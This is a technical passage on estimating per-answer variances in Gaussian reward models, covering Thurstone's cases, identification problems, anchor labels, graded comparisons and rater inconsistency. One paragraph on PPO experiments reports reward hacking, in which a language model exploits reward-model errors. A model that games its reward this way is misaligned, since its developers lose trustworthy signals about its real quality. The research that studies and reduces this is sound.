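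In a small sample, a non-significant test is not evidence that the variances are equal. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt found no sign that Case III described the career preferences of 57 students better than Case V did (p = 0.85). However, 57 votes on one pair give a standard error of 0.17 for ln s, even at the most informative value of z and with known means. The standard error for the log of a single item's variance is then 0.68, so the test could easily miss one variance that is twice another. They note that a larger sample would distinguish the models better.

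### Bayesian sampling

Simulating the latent utilities also avoids the integrals. A Bayesian sampler starts with a prior distribution for the means and variances. It draws latent utilities that agree with the observed votes, then draws new means and variances that fit those utilities, and repeats the two steps thousands of times. The draws approximate the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data. Tsai (2001), in *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms*, used a related method that simulates the unobserved quantities to find the maximum-likelihood estimate instead.

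Sampling gives a whole distribution for each variance, so we can see when one is lopsided or very wide, and a prior that rules out absurd values keeps the estimates from diverging to infinity. But the prior may supply most of the information in an estimate. Suppose the prior for ln s has a standard deviation of 0.5, and we collect 100 votes on a pair with z = 0.2 and known means. The prior contributes an information of 1/0.5² = 4 and the votes contribute 2.5. The posterior standard deviation is 0.39, but over 60% of the information behind it comes from the prior. Comparing the posterior with the prior is a simple way to detect this.

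### Fragile estimates in econometrics

Economists have long used a model with a similar likelihood, the multinomial probit. It applies Thurstone's normal latent utilities to choices among several options, and the analyst estimates how the utilities vary and correlate. The conditions for identifying the model in principle are well understood, but Keane (1992), in *A Note on Identification in the Multinomial Probit Model*, showed that in practice identification is "extremely tenuous" without exclusion restrictions. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable affects the utility of one option and not the others. For example, a rise in bus fares makes buses less attractive but doesn't directly change the appeal of driving. The analyst can then learn which options people see as substitutes by observing what former bus passengers switch to.

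A Gaussian reward model needs a slightly different restriction, which is that at least one feature affects the mean but not the variance. Avoiding an error was such a feature in the previous section's joke example, but the network's design does not prevent any feature from affecting the variance.

The joke example also had a rival explanation, in which jokes distracted annotators from errors. A little algebra shows why such a rival is hard to exclude. Suppose a feature h, equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, multiplies the combined spread by e^γ. The standardised gap becomes

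z = Δe^(−γh) / s ≈ (Δ − γhΔ) / s

When γ is small, the approximation holds, so an equal-variance model in which the feature reduces the effect of a given quality gap by γhΔ predicts almost the same votes as the unequal-variance model.

*Multinomial Probit and Multinomial Logit*, which compares the two models for research on voting, warns that weak identification is difficult to diagnose and may lead to "plausible, yet arbitrary or misleading inferences". It recommends the simpler logit model for many studies of elections with several parties.

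The closest relative of a Gaussian reward model is the heteroskedastic probit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes in which some variables affect the mean and some affect the spread. Luke Keele and David Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, tested it by simulation and found the estimates unreliable, especially when the equation for the spread was slightly wrong. Stephane Hess and John Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argued that models said to distinguish people who choose more randomly from people with different tastes can't do so. They argued that when such a model fits better, it is because it allows a more flexible distribution of tastes. Similarly, if a Gaussian reward model predicts votes better than a Bradley-Terry model, it may be only because it is more flexible.

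### Training a variance head

Neural networks estimate variances by the same likelihood, but in small steps. For each pair, the program works out how the loss would change if each output changed slightly. With c again standing for the soft label, all these derivatives contain the factor

g = φ(z)(Φ(z) − c) / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

which is positive when the first answer did worse than predicted. The derivative of the loss is g/s for the first answer's mean, −g/s for the second's, and −gz/(2s²) for each of the two variances. Training moves every output in the direction that lowers the loss and passes the adjustment back into the weights.

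For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the first answer's mean is 1.41 higher than the second's, so that z = 1 and the predicted share for the first answer is 84%. If an annotator votes for the second answer, the derivatives are 1.08 for the first mean, −1.08 for the second and −0.38 for each variance. Training therefore narrows the gap between the means and raises both variances. If the annotator votes for the first answer, training widens the gap and lowers both variances, but these changes are less than a fifth as large. When 84% of votes go to the first answer, the adjustments cancel on average.

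Both answers' variances receive the same derivative, so the network can learn which answer is divisive only from other pairs with similar answers. The variance derivative is z/(2s) times the size of the mean derivative. This ratio is 35% in the example but would be only 7% at z = 0.2.

A low loss on held-out votes doesn't show that the variances are right. If the true z is 0.2 and the model's s is twice as large as it should be, the combined variance is four times too large, but the average loss rises only from 0.681 to 0.684, or about half a percent. At z = 1 the same mistake raises the loss from 0.437 to 0.497, which is easy to see. A developer can therefore check the variances by measuring the held-out loss on lopsided pairs separately.

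### Which lessons from regression carry over?

Researchers met problems with learned variances much earlier in regression, where the network predicts a number y that the data record directly. The usual loss, apart from a constant, is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, described how a high variance estimate can keep a network from correcting a poor prediction. Early in training, the network predicts some examples badly and raises their variance to account for the error. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so a higher variance weakens the signal that would correct the prediction. The network can then settle on a poor mean, with its error counted as noise. Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own variance,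 treated as a constant when calculating derivatives, which restores some of the lost signal.

The circle also arises with preference data, but the loss of signal is milder because the derivative for the mean, g/s, weakens only in proportion to the standard deviation. Recovery is harder, though. In regression, the term ½ ln σ² pushes an inflated variance down with a steady force on the log scale. The loss for comparisons has no such term. As s grows, the predicted vote approaches 50% and the derivative for ln s approaches zero, so a pair whose variance has become far too large receives hardly any correction from its own votes, though the network may recover through what it learns from other pairs. Multiplying each pair's loss by s, again treated as a constant, would restore the derivative for the means, but it can't add information about the variances.

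Training can also make the variances too small. If each pair has a single vote and the network has learned to pick the winner, lowering the variances still reduces the loss, so long training makes the model overconfident about answers it has already seen. This collapse is less severe than in regression, because the loss for a vote can't fall below zero. A regression network that memorises an example exactly can lower its loss without limit by shrinking σ towards zero. Soft labels from several annotators help whenever the vote is split, since the loss is then smallest at a finite z.

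In a later remedy, *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn et al., 2023) trains the mean as it would be trained under ordinary squared error, so the variance can't disturb it. This is safe in regression because squared error leads to the right average even when the noise differs between examples. The remedy does not carry over to preferences, where the corresponding step would be to fit the means with equal variances and add the variance head afterwards. In the example of items A, B and C, an equal-variance fit puts B above A even with unlimited data, and a variance head trained on top of those fixed means would leave that order wrong.

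## What further data would fix the variances?

Comparisons between answers leave the zero, the unit and the separate variances undetermined. People can supply all three by judging one answer at a time against a fixed standard. Psychologists worked out the mathematics for this long before reward models existed.

### Sorting items one at a time

In the Sanford weight experiment, a subject sorts identical-looking envelopes of different weights into five piles, so that the piles seem equally spaced. Thurstone's *Fechner's Law and the Method of Equal-Appearing Intervals* (1929) examines the limitations of this method, which relies on people keeping the spacing equal. The later method of successive intervals uses only the order of the piles and estimates from the data where on the scale the boundary between each neighbouring pair lies.

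Warren Torgerson set out the general theory in 1958 as the law of categorical judgment. In its simplest form, an item evokes a latent utility from its own normal curve, and the judge places it above a boundary t if that utility exceeds t. The share of judgments that place item i above t is

P(i above t) = Φ((μi − t) / σi)

This is the Case III formula with an opponent that never varies.

Two boundaries are enough to solve for an item's mean and spread. With the lower boundary at 0 and the upper at 1, 84% of judgments might place an item above the lower boundary and 16% above the upper. The inverse of Φ turns these shares into 1 and −1, so the mean lies one standard deviation above the lower boundary and one below the upper. The boundaries are therefore two standard deviations apart, which gives σ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. For a second item with shares of 69% and 31%, the same steps give σ = 1 and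 μ = 0.5. The two items have the same mean, but the second has four times the variance. Direct comparisons between them would split evenly whatever their spreads.

In general, if z1 and z2 are the two converted shares,

σi = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2) and μi = t1 + σi × z1

The boundaries set the zero and the unit, even for items that nobody has compared. They also rule out Tsai's equivalent models, because a fluctuation shared by all the items changes how often each one exceeds a fixed boundary.

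Single judgments are also efficient. For the item with the 84–16 split, each judgment provides a Fisher information of 1.08 about ln σ, so about 93 judgments give a standard error of 0.1. Comparisons took about 910 votes to reach that precision, even with opponents of known mean and spread. The 69–31 item needs about 190 judgments for the same standard error.

With only two boundaries, however, we can't test the model. They yield 2n proportions for n items, as many as there are unknown means and spreads, so normal curves will fit almost any data perfectly. A third boundary adds n proportions and one unknown, its own position. Ten items sorted into four categories therefore leave nine checks on the model.

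Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, ran a test with many more categories, in which two undergraduates sorted eight loudnesses into eight categories. Their judgments showed no significant departures from a logistic version of Thurstone's model. This is encouraging for one person's judgments of a simple sensation, but it is little evidence about how well the model fits many people's judgments of prose.

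### The parallel in signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how people tell a faint signal from background noise, and psychologists also apply it to memory. Suppose people study a list of words and later see both old words and new ones. The familiarity of new words has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while that of old words has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.25.

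In a two-alternative test, a person sees one word of each kind and picks the one that seems more familiar. The model predicts a correct choice with probability Φ(1/√(1 + 1.25²)) = 73%. A model with equal standard deviations of 1 and a gap of 0.88 also predicts 73%, so these choices can't show that the standard deviations differ.

Confidence ratings can fix the variances. If people call a word "probably old" when its familiarity is above 0 and "certainly old" when it is above 1, then 50% of new words pass the first boundary and 16% pass the second. For old words, the shares are 79% and 50%. The inverse of Φ converts these shares to z-scores, which drop by 1 between the boundaries for new words and by 0.8 for old words. The ratio of the drops, 0.8 or 1/1.25, is the standard deviation for new words divided by that for old words. A researcher can calculate it without knowing where the boundaries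 are.

This reasoning assumes that the boundaries do not vary. In *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)*, Rosner and Kochanski (2009) note that critics have often challenged this assumption in signal detection theory. Torgerson's full law lets each boundary vary, but Rosner and Kochanski showed that its long-accepted equation can produce negative probabilities.

For example, suppose an item has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the lower boundary is fixed at 0, and the upper boundary has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The old equation puts 97.7% of judgments below the lower boundary but only 91.0% below the upper one, which leaves −6.7% for the category between them. This happens because independent fluctuations sometimes move the upper boundary below the lower one. Rosner and Kochanski derived a corrected equation, which includes the rating model of signal detection as a special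 case.

### Two anchors in a reward model

Fang and colleagues use the same algebra to repair the Gaussian reward model. They give each answer two anchor labels, which record whether its latent utility reaches a lower threshold t1 and a higher threshold t2. Together the labels class each answer as bad, normal or good. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities that an answer reaches t1 and t2. Fang and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that q1 and q2 uniquely determine the answer's mean r and standard deviation s, by solving the two equations above with r and s in place of μi and σi.

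The joint training loss is

L = L_pref + λ × L_anc

L_pref is the soft-label loss for comparisons. L_anc is the average of −log(predicted probability of the answer's class). The three classes have predicted probabilities 1 − q1, q1 − q2 and q2. The weight λ was 0.1 in the main experiments.

If the thresholds lie too close together, the two labels are nearly redundant, and if a threshold is too extreme, almost every answer falls on the same side of it. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores from which they derived the labels.

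They also prove that the errors in both learned functions shrink as data accumulate, at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. For functions of smoothness 2 and only ten features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data, and a language model has thousands of features.

Fang and colleagues confirmed the principle in a simulation. They generated artificial answers with known means and with standard deviations between 0.01 and 3, and drew the anchor labels from the same latent utilities as the votes. The anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, and it still outperformed the plain Gaussian model even after they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

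### Results on real preference data

The main experiments used four datasets with several votes on each pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not people. Fang and colleagues compared their method with three baselines: Bradley-Terry trained on soft labels, Bradley-Terry trained on majority labels, and a Gaussian reward model without anchors. They took anchor labels from the Skywork reward model and two language-model judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

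The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The last column shows the range across the three anchor sources.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
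| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

Anchors usually improved on the plain Gaussian model, and the predicted probabilities improved too. With Skywork's labels, the cross-entropy (the average negative log of the probability given to the right answer) fell from 0.73 to 0.63 on MultiPref and from 0.96 to 0.72 on HelpSteer3. A model trained on half of the anchor labels still beat nearly all the baselines.

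The gains varied. An eight-billion-parameter Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.2% without anchors and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the best small anchored model beat the best baseline by at most 1.2 percentage points on any dataset.

None of the baselines was trained on the anchor labels, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above every model in the table, so a model trained on its labels may improve simply by learning from a stronger model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels scored 83.8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself scored 81.7%. A useful control would train a model on the same votes and anchor labels but with the same variance for all answers. Any advantage the two-anchor model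 still had over this control would come from the variances.

Anchors also weakened the correlation between the learned means and spreads. Boundaries make it possible to detect a steady rise in variance with quality, which is barely detectable from comparisons. In the earlier table of five items, for example, with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, the weakest item falls above the upper boundary in 6.7% of judgments under equal variances and 2.6% under rising ones. But a weaker correlation doesn't prove that the learned variances are correct, because nobody knows the true correlation for these answers, and random errors in the learned spreads would also weaken the measured one.

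Fang and colleagues then tested whether the reward models, trained on MultiPref, could guide a small language model through best-of-N selection. The language model wrote N answers to each of 500 prompts, with N ranging from 1 to 64, and the reward model picked one answer per prompt. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, served as the "gold" standard for scoring the picks. The anchored models chose better answers than all three baselines, and the one with Skywork's labels did best.

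Fang and colleagues also trained the language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold scores stayed high with the anchored models but soon fell with the plain Gaussian model and with Bradley-Terry trained on majority labels. They attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model.

One variant of best-of-N ranked answers by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, such as r − 1.28s for the 10th percentile. Lower quantiles gave higher gold scores. But the gold scores come from a single model, so this result doesn't show that s measures disagreement between people. Penalising answers whose scores are hard to predict could have the same effect.

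### Whose spread do the anchors measure?

In Proposition 2, q1 is the share of judgments that place an answer above the lower threshold. To estimate it for human evaluators, a developer would need several people to judge the answer. Fang and colleagues instead obtained one score for each answer and applied both thresholds to it. The DeepSeek judges rated six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity, from 1 to 10, and a weighted sum gave the score. The judges ran at temperature zero, which makes a language model return nearly the same output each time, and reward models such as Skywork are deterministic. The share for any one answer is therefore 0 or 1, and the formula has no finite, positive solution for s.

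The network still learns a positive s because it can't predict every label. Suppose it can't distinguish between 100 condolence messages, and the machine judge rates 16 as bad, 68 as normal and 16 as good. The anchor loss is then lowest at the values in the first worked example, where s is half the distance between the thresholds. The network would learn this spread even if people agreed about every message. If the judge rated all 100 as normal, the anchor loss would push s towards zero, even if people disagreed strongly about each one.

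Human votes also affect s, through the other half of the loss, but often only weakly. At z = 0.2, a vote provides information of 0.025 about the spread. One of the machine's anchor labels, like those in the first worked example, provides 1.08, or 0.11 after multiplying by λ. The labels therefore constrain the spread about four times as strongly as the votes do. At z = 1, the votes instead constrain it about four times as strongly as the labels.

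Fang and colleagues check the learned spreads against known values only in the simulation, where the anchor labels and the votes come from the same latent utilities. For the real datasets, they do not report whether an answer's learned spread matches how human votes about it divide. The experiments therefore support using anchors to train a better reward model, but they do not show whether the resulting variance describes the variation in people's judgments.

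Human anchor labels would bring the variance closer to what its designers want. HelpSteer2 already includes human ratings of single answers, which could be turned into such labels. But one label per answer would not be enough, because differences in quality that the network can't detect would count as disagreement. If the network can't distinguish a group of answers whose true means have a variance of 1, and opinions of each answer also have a variance of 1, the anchor loss leads to a variance of 2. Two labels from different people on the same answer can separate quality from disagreement. In this example, the two people's underlying judgments would have a correlation of 0.5, so half of the variance comes from quality and half from disagreement.

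### When raters draw the line in different places

A strict rater may call an answer "normal" that a lenient one calls "good", although both value it equally. Suppose each rater shifts both boundaries by the same personal amount, which has variance τ² across raters and is unrelated to their opinions of the items. The share above a boundary becomes Φ((μi − t)/√(σi² + τ²)), and the two-boundary method recovers σi² + τ² instead of σi². If two answers have variances of 1 and 4 and τ² is 2, the method gives 3 and 6. This preserves the order of the variances and the difference between them, but makes their ratio two instead of four.

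Errors are worse when raters' strictness is correlated with how they value an answer. Raters with high standards may also be the ones who dislike jokes, so the value of a joking answer falls as the boundary rises. The method recovers the variance of the difference between the answer's value and the rater's boundary. The boundary therefore behaves like one more item being compared, and assuming that it never varies is a constraint like fixing the Volkswagen Polo's variance in the car study.

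Comparisons don't involve the boundary, so they offer a partial check. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, anchors give the gap between the means, and the vote gives that gap divided by the square root of the combined variance. Together they imply a combined variance of 5, whereas the anchored variances add up to 9. The excess of 4 is 2τ², so τ² = 2. However, content shared by the two answers would also produce an excess, because a positive correlation between opinions of the answers reduces the variance of the difference between those opinions.

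*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) allows for a mismatch between ratings and comparisons. In its model, a thumbs-up means that an item has beaten a fixed threshold. Ratings and comparisons share one latent utility but have separate parameters for signal quality, and the paper cites earlier evidence that a shared-utility model fits human data well when those parameters are separate. The joint loss of Fang and colleagues uses the same s for both kinds of data, so if the two conflict, the learned variance is a compromise between them.

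Developers can reduce the problem by asking every rater to judge the same set of calibration answers. The results show where each rater places the boundaries between ratings, and the model can use those individual boundaries. This doesn't help if the standard changes with the prompt. If the step from "acceptable" to "good" is twice as large for poems as for tax advice, opinions of poems will appear to have half their true standard deviation. Each prompt would then have its own unit, as it does with comparison data.

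### Other kinds of data

Several other kinds of data provide some of the same information, each with its own assumptions.

| Data | What they can determine | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor labels from several people | Mean and variance of each answer | Boundaries are fixed or known |
| Graded comparisons, as sizes of difference | Gap and variance of the difference for each pair | A grade means the same size of difference everywhere |
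| Graded comparisons, as estimated vote shares | Choice probability only | The estimates are right on average |
| Quality levels from several people | Full distribution over the levels | Everyone uses the levels in the same way |
| Comparisons with shared reference answers | Mean and variance relative to the references | Opinions of answers and references are independent |
| Repeated judgments by one person | How much that person's judgments vary | Earlier judgments don't influence later ones |

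Graded comparisons are attractive because many datasets already contain them. In an earlier example, a 60% vote could come from either two uncontroversial answers or two divisive ones. Suppose annotators say "much better" whenever the difference exceeds one unit. In the uncontroversial pair, 23% would call the first answer much better and 11% would call the second much better. In the divisive pair, the figures would be 50% and 31%. The grades therefore distinguish two cases that produce the same plain vote.

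They still give only the variance of the difference. To find each answer's variance, a developer would need to compare at least three answers in all pairs and assume that opinions of the answers are independent.

Current models of graded data don't do this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on seven grades, from significantly worse to significantly better. The model learns where the boundaries between grades lie on the scale of reward differences, but its logistic noise has the same width for every pair. It would have to fit the uncontroversial and divisive pairs above with equal spreads.

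It averaged 84.3% on RewardBench with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 80.2% for the best method with hand-chosen margins or weights. With Zephyr as the base model, one of those simpler methods scored higher, at 80.7% against 76.8%. On 448 held-out pairs, the Llama version predicted the exact grade for 30% and came within one grade for 73%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if the model orders every training example correctly, stretching the scores and boundaries together always lowers the loss. They prevent this by penalizing large boundaries, which also helps set the unit. In another test, they moved labels by one grade to imitate badly calibrated annotators. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. That is reassuring for ranking, but a variance fitted to such labels would include the annotators'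 calibration errors.

Grades add no information about the variances if they are read as estimates of a vote share. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. The theory requires only that the estimates be right on average. If 80% of people prefer an answer, for example, annotators can say "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, because counting these as 1 and 0.5 gives an average of 0.8. The finer scale reduces the noise in training, and accuracy rose with more grades in the paper's experiments. But the paper also proves that, with unlimited data, every such scale leads to the same loss as plain votes, so it leaves the same variances undetermined.

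*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward model's normal curve with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. This model can represent an answer that people either love or hate, with one peak near 1 and another near 9. But comparisons depend only on the order of the ratings, so an answer certain to be rated 5 beats one certain to be rated 4 just as reliably as a certain 9 beats a certain 1. Training on comparisons also pushes preferred answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

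Labels of bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9) give the ratings an absolute meaning, and the model is trained to put its probability for each answer in the matching range. The labels helped most with calibration. For a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, they cut the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks barely changed, at 74.2% without the labels and 73.9% with them. As a control, two ordinary classifiers were trained on the same preference pairs and labels. The better one reached 70.6%, so the labels alone do not account for the method's accuracy.

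Chen and colleagues collected labels in a way that limits what we can learn about people from the distribution. GPT-4o scored the answers to general prompts, with manual corrections for tasks such as mathematics. Six experts labelled the role-play dialogues, but a label counted only if at least two of them agreed. The model is meant to capture cases where one annotator calls an answer normal and another calls it bad, yet these procedures give each answer a single level before training begins. With separate labels from many people, a developer could count how many chose each level and see the spread and any second peak without assuming a normal curve.

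Using shared reference answers avoids the need for category boundaries. If every new answer to a prompt is compared with the same weak answer and the same strong one, those two serve as the lower and upper thresholds. But people also disagree about the reference answers. If both references have a variance of 1, the calculation adds 1 to every new answer's variance, so true variances of 1 and 4 appear as 2 and 5. Opinions of a new answer may also correlate with opinions of a reference that shares its style. Unless people also compare answers across prompts, each prompt's references set a separate zero and unit, so the variances can't be compared between prompts.

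## What does a fitted variance measure?

A Gaussian reward model uses a single variance per answer to represent everything that makes votes about that answer hard to predict. At least six things can do that, so even a precise estimate of the variance isn't enough to determine what was varying.

| Source of variation | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's inconsistency | An annotator picks the first answer on Monday and the second on Thursday | Averaging several judgments by each person |
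| Lasting differences between people | Some annotators like jokes and others never do | Nothing, as long as the same mix of people votes |
| An ambiguous prompt | Some annotators think a question about Mercury means the planet, others the metal | A clearer prompt |
| Differences in care or skill | A hasty annotator misses a factual error | More time or training |
| The model's ignorance | The training data contain too few legal answers to score a new one accurately | More training data |
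| Wrong assumptions | The model treats opinions of two similar answers as independent | A better model |

Gaussian reward models are meant to measure lasting differences between people. A developer who mistakes variance from another source, such as rushed judgments, for these differences might tailor a chatbot to tastes that nobody has instead of giving the annotators more time.

### Two ways to split 60 to 40

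Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 60 choose the first. It may be that 60 of them always prefer the first answer and 40 always prefer the second. Or each of the 100 may choose the first answer 60% of the time. The soft label is 0.60 in both cases, so a reward model learns the same thing from either group.

We can tell the two groups apart by asking the same people again. Members of the firm camps always repeat their choice, while the unsure judges repeat theirs only 52% of the time. Asking more people doesn't help, because two people picked at random make the same choice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% in both groups.

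In most real groups, votes probably vary both because judges disagree with each other and because each judge wavers. Suppose each judge has a lasting opinion of how much better the first answer is. These opinions are normally distributed across judges, with mean Δ and variance B, and each judgment adds a momentary fluctuation with variance W. The first answer's share of the vote is then Φ(Δ/√(B + W)), which depends on B and W only through their sum. How often a judge votes the same way twice also depends on B/(B + W), the share of the variance that comes from lasting opinions.

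| Share of the variance that lasts | Same person votes the same way twice | Two people vote the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 50% | 68% | 52% |
| 75% | 78% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 52% |

Estimating how much of the variance comes from lasting opinions takes few repeat votes. If 100 people vote twice on a pair that splits 60–40 and 68 of them repeat their vote, the estimated share is 50%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The main danger is that people may remember their first answer and stick to it, which would make a passing whim look like a lasting opinion.

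Repeated votes also can't explain why a difference lasts. An annotator who takes Mercury to be the planet will probably do so again next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes the same problem with annotation instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and they may not disagree about the answers at all. To detect this, a developer has to ask annotators how they understood the task, or clarify it and see whether the difference disappears.

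### Separating the levels

Psychometricians build the distinction between lasting and momentary variation into the model. In Takane's version of Thurstone's model, as Cattelan presents it, judge s feels a difference between items i and j of

(T_si − T_sj) + e_sij

The judge's opinions, T, stay fixed for the whole session, while the error e is new for each pair. Only the errors can produce cycles, so researchers can measure inconsistency without asking any question twice. For example, suppose three items are equally popular on average, and judges' lasting opinions of them are independent and equally variable. No judges produce a cycle if there are no errors, 25% do if every vote is a coin toss, and 13% do if lasting opinions and errors contribute equally to the variance of each difference.

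Tsai and Böckenholt (2002), in *Two-level linear paired comparison models*, put this into a general statistical framework with comparisons at one level and judges at the other. They also warn that the identification problem limits how we can interpret the fitted variances and covariances.

A two-level model can explain part of the lasting variation by the judges' known traits. In the Vienna survey of universities, good knowledge of French raised a student's value for Paris by 0.652, and good knowledge of Italian raised the value for Milan by 1.004. The unit is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in a comparison. A yes-or-no trait contributes the most variance when half the people have it, and that contribution is a quarter of the squared effect. Knowledge of French therefore accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in comparisons with Paris, and knowledge of Italian for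 at most about 20% in comparisons with Milan. A model without these traits would count this variation as unexplained disagreement about Paris and Milan.

A later version by Tsai and Böckenholt gives each item its own momentary variation whenever a judge compares it with another item. If these variations are independent, the error variance of a pair is the sum of its two item variances, and comparing three items in pairs is enough to work out the variance of each. For example, error variances of 3 for A–B, 3 for A–C and 2 for B–C imply 2 for A and 1 each for B and C. This method fails for lasting opinions because they aren't independent across items; people who like one bland answer tend to like another. So it is easier to estimate from comparisons how erratic people's judgments of an answer are than how much people disagree about it. Maydeu-Olivares's simulations showed that even estimating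 how erratic the judgments are takes a lot of data.

### Noisy items or noisy judges?

Case III gives each item its own spread and treats all judges alike. The opposite approach gives each judge a spread and treats all items alike. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, assigned each judge u an accuracy γ_u, so that

P(u prefers i to j) = Φ(γ_u(μi − μj) / √2)

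A judge with twice the accuracy has half the spread. In two real tasks, the model ranked English texts by difficulty and countries by population better than existing methods did.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) applied the idea to reward models in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They multiply the reward difference by a "rationality" scale that depends on information about the annotator, such as age or education, and pass the product through the logistic curve. Their algorithm alternates between updating the rewards and updating the scale. Doubling all rewards and halving every scale would leave the choice probabilities unchanged, so part of the scale must be fixed in advance. For example, the scale might be 1 for an ordinary annotator and 1 + γ for an expert, where γ is learned.

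Noisy items and noisy judges can produce the same pattern of choices if different judges see different items. Suppose every pair has the same gap in quality, hasty judges compare only poems, and careful judges compare only tax answers. The choice probabilities are then the same whether poems have twice the spread of tax answers or hasty judges have twice the spread of careful ones.

| Share choosing the better answer | If poems are noisier | If hasty judges are noisier |
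|---|---|---|
| Careful judges on tax answers | 84% | 84% |
| Hasty judges on poems | 69% | 69% |
| Careful judges on poems | 69% | 84% |
| Hasty judges on tax answers | 84% | 69% |

If careful judges see only tax answers and hasty judges see only poems, the data contain only the first two rows, and both explanations fit. A dataset with one annotator per prompt has the same problem unless it records which annotator judged each prompt and each annotator judges many kinds of prompt. Having both groups judge both kinds of answer separates the explanations.

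Judge-specific noise can also hide real disagreement, because these models assume that all judges share the same scores. Suppose an annotator firmly disagrees with the majority on half the pairs, and all the score gaps are the same size. The best-fitting accuracy is zero, the same as for a coin toss. If the annotator disagrees on most pairs, the accuracy is negative, which Jin and colleagues describe as adversarial. But a religious user who always prefers a religious condolence message would repeat every vote, and is neither careless nor hostile.

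Liu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the rewards. These measure uncertainty from limited data, which shrinks as data accumulate, whereas disagreement between people does not. The variance fitted by a Gaussian reward model can include both. Suppose the true combined variance of two answers is 2, but the network's estimate of the gap between their means has an error with variance 1. On pairs it hasn't memorised, the network predicts votes best with a combined variance of 3. If the fitted variance falls when the developer adds training data of the same kind, part of it probably came from limited data.

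### How consistent are people?

Few preference datasets include repeat judgments by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about how chatbots use their memory, is an exception. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When the first verdict was "slightly better", they did so in only 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), which implies a rate of 74% for the other 46.

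A person who picks their favourite in every pair 80% of the time would repeat 68% of their votes, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the sample is small, and the 59% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so "slightly better" verdicts could be nearly random or about as reliable as the average verdict. Participants could also answer "about the same", so a vote that wasn't repeated was not necessarily reversed.

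We need to know how often people agree with themselves to interpret agreement between different people. If everyone had the same leanings and picked the same favourite 80% of the time, two votes would agree 68% of the time, whether they came from one person or two. Agreement between people is evidence of lasting differences only if it is lower than self-agreement. In the Vienna survey, two randomly chosen students would agree on about 56% of comparisons, averaged over the fifteen pairs with undecided votes split equally. That is low, but without repeated votes we can't tell how much their tastes differ. Agreement in a dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference is also hard to interpret, because its developers kept the three annotations that agreed most.

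Ratings provide more evidence of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed only in wording.

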